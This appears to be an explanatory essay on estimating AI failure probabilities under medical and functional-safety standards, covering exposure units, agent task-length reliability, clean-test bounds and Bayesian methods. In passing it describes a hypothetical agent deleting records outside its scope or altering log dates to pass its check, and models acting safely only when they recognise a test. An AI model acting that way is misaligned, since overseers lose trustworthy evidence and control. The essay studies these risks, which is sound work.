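ISO's *Medical devices* (2026), a technical specification also known as ISO/TS 24971-2, covers how to apply ISO 14971 to devices that use machine learning. It was published in June and adds no requirements to ISO 14971. The final draft keeps the definition of risk as probability combined with severity, and its clause on estimating risk is less than a page long.

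NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), a review by a certification and consulting organization, found the specification strong on identifying hazards and weak on numbers. NSF praised its 15-row table, which links hazards such as biased data and overtrust to possible harms and controls. Overtrust affects the calculation above because a nurse who has come to trust the program will catch fewer than 95 percent of its errors. The specification mentions topics such as sample sizes and thresholds for detecting drift (a gradual change in the data or in performance) but does not develop them. Manufacturers therefore have to work out their own way to estimate probability.

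Makers may also lack real-world experience with similar devices and so underestimate the risk, according to BSI's *Application of BS EN ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (2023), the British and American guide on which the ISO committee drew.

The specification excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. The summary of the first final draft, ISO's *Medical devices* (2025), did not mention this exclusion, which was in place by the second draft. NSF called the exclusion "conceptually leaky" because language models fit the specification's own definition of machine learning. A specification can exclude part of a category without contradicting itself, but this border is hard to draw. For example, a maker that uses a language model only to sort reports into "urgent" and "not urgent" would have to decide whether the guidance applies and justify that decision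 in its risk file.

### Systematic capability

IEC 61508 goes further in separating hardware from software. Engineers assign each safety function a safety integrity level from 1 to 4, and each level has a numerical target. At level 3, for example, a function that acts only on demand must have an average probability of dangerous failure between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 per demand. They calculate whether random hardware failures stay within that target. The calculation excludes systematic faults, which need a different method.

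In IEC 61508, systematic capability is a rating from 1 to 4 of the confidence that systematic faults will not keep a component from meeting the corresponding safety integrity level when people use it as its safety manual directs. The rating depends on how the component's makers specified, designed and tested it. For software, Part 3 of the standard lists the techniques developers should use at each level, with more demanding techniques at higher levels. A rating of 3 describes how the software was developed and cannot be converted into an observed failure rate.

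Two components with the same rating can together count as one level higher if the safety function fails only when both are faulty and the two are sufficiently independent. A company might want to use this rule by running two AI models and acting only when they agree, but the models may not be independent enough. Two copies of one model share every fault, and two models trained on mostly the same text may share many.

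Standards bodies have begun to apply this approach to AI. *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024), a technical report still current in August 2026, covers three uses: AI inside a safety function, a conventional safety function that guards AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. The conventional guard is the easiest to fit into the older standards. If an ordinary program blocks every deletion outside the log agent's storage area, developers can write down what that program must do and check each line of it. The blocker then needs systematic capability, but the agent does not.

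The committee is replacing the report with a series, TS 22440. *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for the first part from the German standards body DIN, describes requirements for the same three uses, to be applied together with existing functional safety standards. According to BSI, the series applies to all types of AI and includes specific details on machine learning. The series was not finished in spring 2026. On 11 April, ISO/IEC closed comments on a committee draft of the third part, which will contain examples.

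### Reviewing code that nobody wrote

A required level of rigor is useful only if someone can carry out the tasks it calls for. For an ordinary program at criticality index 1, a reviewer takes a requirement such as "keep the valve shut if the reading is blank", finds the lines that implement it, reads them and checks that tests exercise them. A trained model has no such lines. The code that runs the model is short and reveals almost nothing about how the model will behave, and no reviewer can read the weights as instructions.

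US Navy researchers Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards (2021) noted in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* that safety teams assess traditional software by reviewing its code and by strict coverage testing, which must show that each condition in each decision can change the outcome by itself. Neither method works on a trained system. Testing every input is possible in theory for some designs, but it takes too much computing time even for small systems. The researchers concluded that a team would likely be unable to complete all the required tasks for an AI function that could cause a catastrophe and had an index of 1.

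Nagy and colleagues' main advice was to give the AI less control. In their fictional project, two robots carry hazardous packages to one recipient, and an image-recognition network takes over the steering for the last stretch. Delivery to the wrong person is a catastrophic mishap. If the network steers alone, the index is 1 and the code must be analyzed. If enough independent safeguards are added to make the function redundant fault tolerant, the index is 2 and code analysis is no longer required. They acknowledged that such safeguards are harder to add with AI, because the AI is often the only system that processes the data. The problem is worse for a general agent, since people want agents so that they don't have to confirm each step.

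Even if the team lowers the index to 2, it must still analyze the architecture and design, and it isn't clear what either analysis would mean for a trained network. *Functional Hazard Analysis (FHA) and Subsystem Hazard Analysis (SSHA)* (Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards, 2021) lists this as an open question for architecture, design and code, given that even a developer may have a limited understanding of how the network works.

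Another approach is to apply the rigor to the data and training. The Navy team proposed special analysis for any function that developers build from approximations, such as simulated data, or from a sample of the cases it will meet. A reviewer could then trace the requirement "deliver only to the recipient" to training images of people who resemble the recipient, and to separate tests with such people in the rain. This tracing is useful and will find gaps, but it is weaker evidence than a code review. A reviewer can't identify which images will make the network turn away from a stranger, as they could identify the line of code that keeps a valve shut.

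In 2023, a speaker at a conference of the NDIA, a US defense industry association, reviewed the military standard and found no guidance on AI, though a revision was under way. A company that applied the current edition to the log-cleaning agent would have to record the agent's contribution to risk as high, because the agent has an index of 1 and there is no way to analyze its code. An engineer who skipped the software procedure and guessed that the same $3 million mishap was "remote" would record a medium risk, which the users' representative would not have to approve.

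## Per query, per user or per year

An engineer who calls the agent's mishap "remote" also has to say how much use the word covers, because changing only the unit of exposure can change the category. Suppose the agent handles one request a night, has a 0.0039 probability of leaving its scope on each request (the invented figure from the earlier example), and destroys billing records whenever it does. Per request, the mishap is "occasional" under the military standard's example bounds. Over a year of nightly requests, the agent has a 76 percent chance of causing it at least once, which is "frequent".

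### From one use to many

If each use fails with probability *p* and the uses are independent, all *n* of them succeed with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

When *n* × *p* is far below 1, the chance of at least one failure is almost exactly *n* × *p*, which is why multiplication was good enough for the single valve. As *n* grows, this chance levels off at 1, but the expected number of failures, *n* × *p*, keeps rising. The expected number is still *n* × *p* if the uses are not independent, but the chance of at least one failure is then usually lower than the formula gives, because clustered failures leave more stretches of use with none.

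The difference can be large for AI agents. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a 2024 benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 61 percent of retail tasks on one attempt and 25 percent on all eight attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2 percent. The chance of at least one failure in eight attempts was thus 75 percent, compared with the 98 percent the formula gives. The model could probably do some tasks nearly always and others almost never, so repeating a task added less risk than moving on to a new one.

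### One failure, several categories

A hypothetical chatbot fails in a particular harmful way once in 10 million queries. It answers 100 million queries a day from 5 million users, who each send 20. We assume for now that every query carries the same risk.

| Unit of exposure | Queries | Chance of at least one failure | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query | 1 | 0.0000001 | Improbable |
| One user for a day | 20 | 0.000002 | Remote |
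| One user for a year | 7,300 | 0.0007 | Remote |
| One user for ten years | 73,000 | 0.007 | Occasional |
| The whole service for a day | 100 million | Over 0.9999, with about ten failures expected | Frequent |

Under the standard's matrix, a failure that can kill someone is a medium risk if its likelihood is measured per query, a serious risk if measured per user-year and a high risk if measured for the service. A company that reports the per-query figure would not need the users' representative to agree to the risk, even though it expects ten such failures every day.

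The standard's term "single item" has an obvious meaning for valves but not for chatbots. A chatbot company could treat each user's account as an item and have a fleet of 5 million. It could also treat the whole service as one item, since every user relies on the same weights, and then the single-item category is "frequent". The "life" of the item is also unclear. For a user who sends 20 queries a day, the probability of a failure passes the upper bound of "remote" after 10,000 queries, or about 500 days, and few developers keep a model version in service for much longer than that.

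### When a few users carry the risk

Now suppose that 1 percent of users carry all the risk, perhaps because the failure arises only in conversations about drug doses. The service still fails ten times a day, but all ten failures fall on 50,000 people. Their chance per query is 1 in 100,000, and over a year it comes to

1 − (1 − 0.00001)⁷³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.07,

which is "probable". The other 99 percent face no risk from this failure at all. The average user-year figure of 0.0007 describes nobody, though it is a fair estimate for a user about whom the company knows nothing. Once the company can tell who asks about doses, it has no good reason to keep using the average for them.

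Some users are also more exposed because they use a service more. According to OpenAI, teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2 percent use it for more than three hours in a row (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). A three-hour session equals at least twelve days of average use. A per-user average would understate a heavy user's risk because of the extra hours, and would understate it further if failures become more likely in long conversations, since risk would then grow faster than hours of use.

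### Who needs which unit

A user wants to know how likely the failure is to happen to them, so the useful unit is a year of their own use, or however long they expect to keep using the service. The estimate should be based on data from people with similar usage.

The operator needs at least two units. A rate per query is best for comparing model versions because it doesn't change when the service becomes more popular. For planning, the operator needs the number of failures per day, since ten cases a day may keep a support team busy, while a thousand would need a different kind of organization. If traffic grows a thousandfold while the per-query rate stays at 1 in 10 million, a service that had ten failures a day will have 10,000.

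A regulator has to care about the total, which in the example is 3,650 failures a year, and about the group that fares worst. It may also want failures per completed task, to compare the service with whatever people would use instead. A per-user rate leaves out members of the public who are harmed without using the service, such as someone whose money a fraudster steals with a chatbot's help. The relevant figure for the public is the expected number of harms per year in the whole population or, for a failure that could harm thousands at once, the chance that it happens anywhere in a year.

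### How older fields chose their units

IEC 61508 has two scales because, as Zhao notes, some safety functions act on discrete demands and others control a process continuously. A function that acts at most about once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, has a limit per demand. One that acts more often, or all the time, has a limit per hour. At safety integrity level 3, the limits are 1 in 1,000 per demand and 1 in 10 million per hour. These nearly agree for a function that gets one demand a year, because failing once in 1,000 demands then means failing dangerously about once in 8.8 million hours.

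Leaving out the unit can greatly change what a requirement means. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the requirement for level 4, the highest level, as a dangerous failure probability below 1 in 100,000, without saying whether this is per demand or per hour. That number is the strict end of the level 4 range if it is per demand, but the limit for level 1, the lowest level, if it is per hour.

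In aviation, Rabanser and colleagues cite a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Flight hours suit aircraft because airlines log them and because they don't depend on how many seats are full. A fleet that flew 50 million hours a year at that rate would have one such error in 20 years. The chatbot above answers 36.5 billion queries a year, so to fail that rarely it would need a failure probability of about 1 in 730 billion queries. At that volume, a small failure probability per query can still lead to many failures a year, though this doesn't mean that chatbots need aviation's target for every kind of failure.

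The usual unit for driving is the mile. In the California tests that Pan and colleagues analyzed, Waymo's cars left autonomous mode 224 times and Zoox's 58 times, but Zoox's rate per 1,000 miles was about seven times as high (0.593 compared with 0.083). A company that tests on harder streets will look worse, but distance still works tolerably well because it measures both the service the rider gets and the opportunities for something to go wrong. No unit in common use does both for language models. Zhao lists responses, tokens (the text fragments that a model reads and writes), tasks, conversations and hours of service as possible units. A long answer and a short one count the same per response, and converting any of these units into another requires knowing how people use the service.

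### Tasks with many steps

An agent's task may take five steps or five hundred, but a per-query failure rate counts either as one request. A failure rate per task-hour depends on the speed of the computers, so faster chips would raise it unless they also made the agent more careful.

The simplest conversion assumes that each step succeeds independently with the same probability *r*, so a task of *H* steps succeeds with probability *r* to the power *H*. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested this on nine models, mostly small or old ones. In one test, an agent had to follow a hidden chain of links in which each step revealed only the next link. DeepSeek-V3 always succeeded with two or four links, but succeeded 67 percent of the time with eight and 27 percent with sixteen. A constant rate that gives 67 percent at eight links would give 82 percent at four and 45 percent at sixteen,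 so the failure rate per step rose as the chain got longer. The evidence is thin, because every score in this test is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests only 15 runs per score. A few small models also did better on longer chains than on shorter ones.

Mittal also found that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and concluded that the risk of failure rises during a task. This doesn't follow, because the agents rarely recovered from an error, so more of the later steps belonged to runs that had already gone wrong. Accuracy per step would have fallen even if the chance of a first error had been constant. Mittal's projection to other tasks gives 42 percent success at eight steps from a mean per-step reliability of 0.61, but 0.61⁸ is about 2 percent. Averaging over models and tasks, some with nearly perfect reliability, could explain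 the gap, in which case the mean can't be used to convert from steps to tasks.

Human working time is another possible unit. Khanal and colleagues ran ten open models on 396 tasks that take a person anywhere from under five minutes to over two hours. Between the shortest and longest groups, the average partial-credit score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 on software tasks, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document processing. An hour of human work is therefore a different amount of exposure to failure in each field.

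### What time horizons can show

METR, an organization that measures AI abilities, publishes the best-known data on agents and task length. It estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord observed that a constant failure rate per human-minute fit METR's data well, which would give each agent a half-life. In February 2026, after further curve fitting, Ord concluded that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on, so an agent that gets through the first hour would be less likely to fail in the second.

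Ruiqi Zhao (2026), a different Zhao, disputes this in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showing that a curve of success against task length cannot reveal how the failure rate changes within a task. ("Hazard" is the statistical term for a momentary failure rate.) Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 10 percent chance of failure in each hour, and half are hard, with a 60 percent chance. An agent then completes 65 percent of one-hour tasks and 48.5 percent of two-hour tasks. The failure rate appears to fall from 35 percent in the first hour to about 25 percent in the second, but only because most of the hard tasks have already failed. The hourly chance of failure within each task stays the same.

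Running each task twice can help separate the two explanations. In the example, the chance that two one-hour runs of the same task both succeed is the average of 0.9² and 0.4², or 48.5 percent, the same as the chance that a single two-hour run succeeds. These chances always match when failure rates are constant, whatever the mix of tasks. If the failure rate rises during a task, the two-hour run is less likely to succeed than the pair of one-hour runs, and if the rate falls, it is more likely to.

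When Ruiqi Zhao applied this idea to METR's records, no model's failure rate showed a statistically clear decline. In the older of two data releases, comparing runs started at separate times suggested a rising failure rate for the five most capable models. In the newer release, the same comparison was possible for five of the most capable models and suggested a rise for three. When the analysis included only tasks that METR had timed people doing, not those with estimated times, none of the ten most capable models showed a clear rise.

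This assumes that repeated runs are independent once the task is fixed, that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, that the success curve has a particular mathematical shape, and that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task continued. The data can't confirm any of these assumptions. The last seems the most doubtful, since longer tasks may be harder in ways that the time a human needs doesn't capture. This evidence doesn't seem to prove that risk declines, and rising risk looks plausible for some models.

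The dispute matters when assigning a likelihood category because companies test agents on short tasks and then give them long ones. For example, an agent might fail on 2 percent of one-hour jobs when the company wants to know the failure rate for eight-hour jobs.

| Failure rate during the job | Chance of failure in eight hours | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as in the fits behind Ord's later view (Weibull shape 0.7) | 8% | Probable |
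| Stays constant | 15% | Frequent |
| Rises in proportion to the time elapsed (Weibull shape 2) | 73% | Frequent |

The shape is the exponent in a standard formula for times to failure, and a value of 2 is close to the middle of Ruiqi Zhao's estimates for the most capable models. These estimates are for failure to finish a task. Nobody has shown that an agent's chance of leaving its scope follows the same pattern, and that chance might depend more on how many credentials the agent comes across than on how long it works.

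For agents, the safest unit is still a complete run of a stated kind and length. Xingyu Zhao, who proposed that unit, gives the example of a company that would accept a particular version of a customer-support model only if it had 95 percent confidence that the chance of a serious failure in one billing-dispute conversation was below 2.5 percent. The numbers are made up, but the claim specifies the users, the version, the unit and the severity. The company can then calculate an hourly or yearly figure from the number of such conversations.

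### Rates that developers have published

A few developers have released rates from real use, mostly about users in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives each rate both per weekly user and per message. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations on whether they could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, and on whether the user showed signs of being vulnerable.

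| What the developer counted | Rate per user | Rate per message or conversation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% of weekly users | 0.01% of messages |
| OpenAI: signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% of weekly users | 0.05% of messages (a wider definition) |
| OpenAI: signs of emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% of weekly users | 0.03% of messages |
| Anthropic: severe potential to distort beliefs | Not given | Under 1 in 1,000 conversations |
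| Anthropic: severe user vulnerability | Not given | About 1 in 300 conversations |

The two companies' figures can't be ranked, because they count different things in different units. OpenAI's figures for psychosis and mania also show that the independence formula fits people poorly. If the average user sent 21 messages a week (an assumed number), and each message had an independent 0.01 percent chance of showing signs of either, about 0.21 percent of users would show them each week. The reported 0.07 percent is a third of that, which would mean that a small group of users send several such messages each.

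Converting a weekly rate to a yearly one is harder. If the same people show signs of suicidal planning every week, the yearly rate is also 0.15 percent of users. If different people do so every week, it is 7.8 percent. On the military standard's scale, the first rate is "occasional" and the second "probable", and OpenAI's weekly figure isn't enough to determine which is closer to the true rate.

The measured rates are also uncertain. OpenAI warns that for events this rare, even an accurate detector may flag more false cases than real ones, and that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. The rates are still widely cited. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) applied the 2025 rate of 0.15 percent to 900 million weekly users and got more than 1.35 million people a week. This estimate assumes that the rate has stayed the same.

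OpenAI's percentages in the table estimate how often people in distress use ChatGPT, which is the exposure for a failure such as encouraging self-harm, not the failure rate. Multiplying them by the share of those conversations in which the model responded badly would give a failure rate. OpenAI estimated that its update cut undesired responses in real suicide and self-harm conversations by 65 percent, but it didn't publish the rate before the update.

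Later test results don't fill the gap. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* (2026), OpenAI said that its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99 percent of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86 percent for an earlier model. Multiplying the remaining 1 percent by 1.35 million people would not give the number of bad responses per week, because the 1 percent is a share of simulated responses and each person may receive many responses.

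More recently, OpenAI has started to report some misbehavior per 100,000 turns, where a turn is one reply from the model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares forecast and actual rates in this unit, on a chart that runs from 1 to 100. These rates measure what the model did, so they are much closer to what is needed to assign a likelihood category. Even at a rate of 1 in 100,000 turns, someone who received 20 replies a day for a year would have about a 7 percent chance of getting at least one case of misbehavior, if the risk were spread evenly. The harm would depend on the kind of misbehavior, and most cases may do none.

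### Counts without a denominator

Most public records of AI failures are collections of incidents. Journalists, researchers and courts describe what went wrong, and a database stores the descriptions. A count from such a database is related to a failure rate by

number of reports = failure rate × exposure × chance that a failure gets reported.

Usually only the number of reports is known. Suppose a database lists 10 incidents of one kind in one year and 40 in the next. If use grew tenfold, the failure rate fell by 60 percent. If use stayed the same, the rate quadrupled, or only doubled if people also became twice as likely to report a failure.

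The chance that someone reports a failure is hard to estimate because people may not notice it or may even like it. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. A record of complaints would miss many of these conversations.

Digital Trends repeats a Wall Street Journal count of at least seven suicides, one murder-suicide and one mass shooting linked to long ChatGPT conversations in 2025. Dividing these nine cases by 900 million weekly users gives 1 in 100 million, which isn't a useful failure rate because most of those users never had a long conversation about distress. The count may also be too low, because reporters may not know of every case, or too high, because some of the deaths might have occurred without the chatbot.

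Pan and colleagues want incident registries to publish the deployed population, task-hours or tool calls with each account. Until registries do so, a count can still set a lower limit on the rate if the exposure has a known maximum. Suppose investigators confirm three cases of an agent deleting records outside its scope, and vendors can show that companies have deployed such agents at most 100,000 times. Then at least 3 in 100,000 deployments have failed in this way, which rules out "improbable" per deployment. No count of reports could rule out "frequent", because an unknown number of failures may have gone unreported.

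## What failure-free testing can show

Incident counts are hard to interpret because nobody knows how much use produced them. A developer testing its own model knows how many tests it ran, but it will usually find zero cases of a rare failure. Zero failures in 10,000 tests puts an upper limit on the failure rate, but doesn't show that the rate is zero.

### The limit after a clean run

As with repeated uses, *n* independent tests that each fail with probability *p* all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A long clean run would be unlikely if *p* were large, so a statistician looks for the value of *p* at which the chance of a clean run is only 5 percent:

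(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on its failure probability is about 3/*n*. If the true probability were above that limit, a run of *n* tests without a failure would happen less than 5 percent of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95 percent chance that the true probability is below the limit, because that chance also depends on what the tester knew beforehand. At 99 percent confidence, the limit is about 4.6/*n*. If the model fails one of the *n* tests, the 95 percent limit is about 4.7/*n*.

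The hypothetical chatbot from the last section answers 100 million queries a day.

| Clean test queries | 95% upper limit per query | Failures a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 300 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 10 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 every ten days |

After 10,000 clean queries, the developer can't rule out 30,000 failures a day, although the true number may be zero. A failure rate of 3 in 10,000 is "remote" per query on the military standard's example scale. But a user who sends 7,300 queries a year would have an 89 percent chance of at least one failure at that rate, so the test can't rule out "frequent" per user-year.

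The statistical annex to IEC 61508 uses the same arithmetic. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces its table, which requires 300,000 demands without a failure to claim safety integrity level 4 from past use at 95 percent confidence. Three divided by 300,000 is 1 in 100,000, the strict end of the range for that level. A function that works continuously needs 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

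### Rates too low to test

Testing alone can't show that a system meets the failure rates aircraft makers aim for, as Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and Littlewood and Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993).

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. At that rate, its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies side by side would take 114 years on average to produce one failure. They added that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than 10 copies.

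Engineers might hope to reach such a rate by combining less reliable parts. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails once in a million runs, and the system follows the majority. If the versions fail independently, two of them fail together about 3 times in a trillion runs. A system that runs once a second would then fail about once in 93 million hours. Butler and Finelli objected that nobody can confirm independence at such low rates without the impossible amount of testing the design was meant to avoid. Without independence, the chance of a failure in any one hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100. They cited an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

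Littlewood and Strigini asked how long a program that has run cleanly will continue to do so. For an assessor who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance of another *t* clean hours after *t*₀ clean hours is

*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours and about a 0.1 percent chance of surviving the next million. An assessor who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion. Prior knowledge can shorten the test, but only if it is very strong. In one example, an assessor who tests for only 1,000 hours and wants to claim an even chance of surviving a million essentially has to believe that claim before the test begins.

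Both papers dealt mainly with systems that run continuously. Butler and Finelli made an exception for systems that act rarely and that testers can run much faster than in service. If a program handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the one-in-a-billion case takes 1.3 years on one machine. They didn't expect this to help with flight controls, which process ten or more inputs a second. Language models are closer to the exception, because a developer can run thousands of conversations at once. The chatbot above gets 30 million queries in about seven hours of normal traffic.

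The difficulty then shifts to judging the results. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheaper computing had made much longer tests possible, but noted that this makes doubts matter more about the test equipment and the oracle, which decides whether an output is a failure. If a person needs one minute to judge each output, 30 million outputs take 500,000 hours, or a year's work for about 250 people. A second model can judge faster. But if it misses one failure in five at random, a clean run of 30 million outputs gives only as much evidence as 24 million judged perfectly. If it always misses a certain kind of failure, the run provides no evidence about that kind.

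Littlewood and Strigini also corrected a common misreading of their earlier paper. Other writers had cited it for a fixed limit on the reliability anyone can demonstrate, often 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had shown only how much failure-free operation each claim requires, and they left readers to judge whether that much was feasible. If it isn't, the remaining choices are to keep the system out of service, to deploy it with limited confidence, or to set a looser requirement and defend it openly as a decision about acceptable risk.

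### Conservative Bayesian inference

Assessors usually know something about the failure rate before a test starts. In Bayesian inference, they express this knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and update it with the test results. But few people can justify a complete distribution, and when a test produces few or no failures, the resulting estimate depends heavily on details of the prior that the assessor made up for convenience.

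Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a belief the assessor can defend, such as "I am 80 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000". Many distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favorable conclusion. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to self-driving cars and compared the results with the classical figures from a study by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute.

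Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. By the classical method, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a fatality to show with 95 percent confidence that their fatality rate is no higher.

The Bayesian assessor believes, with confidence *θ*, that the car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. In the worst case that fits this belief, the car is exactly 100 times safer with probability *θ*, and otherwise it is only just worse than a human. A car that is only just worse is the hardest kind of unacceptable car to detect, because it can drive the most miles without a fatality. If *h* is the human rate and *g* is the goal of *h* ÷ 100, the result for a clean run reduces to

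miles needed = ln(19 × (1 − *θ*) ÷ *θ*) ÷ (*h* − *g*),

where 19 represents the odds of 95 to 5.

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

Zhao and colleagues reported the figures for 10 and 90 percent, and the others follow from the formula. An assessor with an even prior needs almost exactly the classical mileage. An assessor who is already 95 percent sure needs no miles, which shows that the reduction in mileage comes from the belief. The belief also limits what testing can show. This assessor can't claim that the car is more than 100 times safer than a human, however far it drives, because nothing in the prior supports such a claim.

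The assessor therefore needs a good reason for the 90 percent. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) suggests starting with the share of similar systems, passed by similar verification, that proved free of safety faults after long use. Failure-free simulations can raise the figure. According to the paper, the best source of confidence is a simple safety subsystem, such as one that brings the car to a stop, because engineers can build it without machine learning and verify it by conventional methods.

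Assessors rarely have grounds for a strong prior belief that a learned model is reliable. Nobody can yet prove that the design of a large network is correct, and few models similar to a given version have long operating records. A developer's past success doesn't help much either. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a development method has succeeded in all *n* of its projects, an assessor with no other information should expect the next to succeed with probability (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). Reaching 90 percent therefore takes eight successes. Counting each one as a success requires confirming that the earlier system met its very low target failure rate, which takes the same long testing. They also pointed out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two software products are.

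A strong prior might be reasonable for an ordinary program that blocks deletions outside the storage area, but not for the log-cleaning agent. A chatbot developer who wants to claim at most 1 failure in 10 million queries, but is only 10 percent confident that the model is 100 times better than that, needs about 52 million failure-free queries instead of 30 million.

### When 10,000 tests count as 200

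The 3/*n* limit assumes independent tests. People who test language models often write a template, such as a question about how much of a drug to give a child of a certain weight, and fill it in many ways. A model that handles one variant correctly will probably handle the others too.

Survey statisticians have a formula for how much such linked results are worth. If *N* tests come in groups of *m*, and *r* is the correlation between two results from the same group, the effective number of tests is

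*N* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*).

With 100 templates, 100 variants of each and a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives 10,000 ÷ 50.5, or about 200 independent tests. The upper limit rises from 0.03 percent to 1.5 percent. This is only a rough guide for a run with no failures, because the formula describes the precision of an average. For the same correlation, a common model of clustered results (the beta-binomial) gives a limit of about 0.6 percent, which is still about 20 times the naive 0.03 percent.

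The tester can't estimate the correlation from a clean run, because every result is the same, so the estimate has to come from related tests in which some variants failed. Grouped questions in benchmarks raise the same problem, according to work by Miller that Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues cite. Writing 10,000 different questions takes more work than filling in 100 templates, but it provides much stronger evidence.

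### Tests that do not resemble use

Even independent tests put an upper limit on the failure rate only for the mix of inputs that the tester drew from. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts running on 1 March 2016, it completes 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020. The 3/*n* limit then puts its failure rate below about 1 in 11,700 per hour, but it fails the next day. A period without a leap day is not a fair sample of the calendar, but an assessor could correct for this only by knowing in advance that leap days matter.

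Testers of language models can easily leave out conditions that matter. They may use short sessions when real conversations run for hours, or prompts in English when many users write in other languages. Zhao notes that such a mismatch biases the estimate, and running more of the same tests doesn't remove the bias.

A learned model's behavior can also depend on signs that an input comes from a test, such as a fictional company name, an unusually tidy set of files or a password left in plain view. If training has linked such signs to careful behavior, the model may act more carefully in tests than in real work. Suppose 10,000 tests produce no failures, but 99 percent of the prompts contain these signs and the model never fails when they are present. Only the other 100 tests then provide evidence about real use, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 percent. If every prompt contains the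 signs, the tests provide no evidence about real use.

If a model behaves safely only because it recognizes a test, its results look the same as a safe model's. A tester can remove the obvious signs of a test and check whether the model's behavior changes, but only for signs the tester has thought of. An assessor should therefore be suspicious of a very low upper limit on the failure rate if it comes from artificial prompts, even if the number of independent tests is large.

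### Kinds of failure that nobody has listed

The company with the log-cleaning agent can define and test for leaving the authorized area, even if the agent has never done it. If the tests find no such failure, 3/*n* is an upper bound on its rate. The bound doesn't cover a kind of failure that nobody has thought of. Suppose the agent stays inside its area but changes the dates on recent logs so that it is allowed to delete them. A test that checks only for actions outside the area will record no failure.

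It is still possible to estimate how likely a new kind of failure is, using a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and that statisticians call the Good-Turing estimate. Suppose the company has logged 1,000 failures of all kinds and sorted them by kind, and 12 of them are the only one of their kind. The estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is

12 ÷ 1,000 = 1.2 percent.

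We can see why by shuffling the log, so that each of the 1,000 failures is equally likely to come last. The last failure would be new only if it was one of the 12, since every other failure would have an earlier match. The next failure is in nearly the same position, so its chance of being new is nearly the same.

The 1.2 percent is the chance that any one failure is of a new kind. If the agent fails on 0.39 percent of requests, as in the earlier example, a new kind appears about once in 21,000 requests. A company that sends one request a night would wait 58 years on average, but a vendor with 1,000 such customers would see a new kind about every three weeks.

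The Good-Turing estimate can be far off. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz that limits the estimate's error. For 1,000 failures at 95 percent confidence, the error is at most about 16 percentage points, so the true chance could be as high as 17 percent. The guarantee has to hold for every possible mix of kinds of failure, and the actual error is usually smaller, but a company that wants a firm upper limit can't use 1.2 percent.

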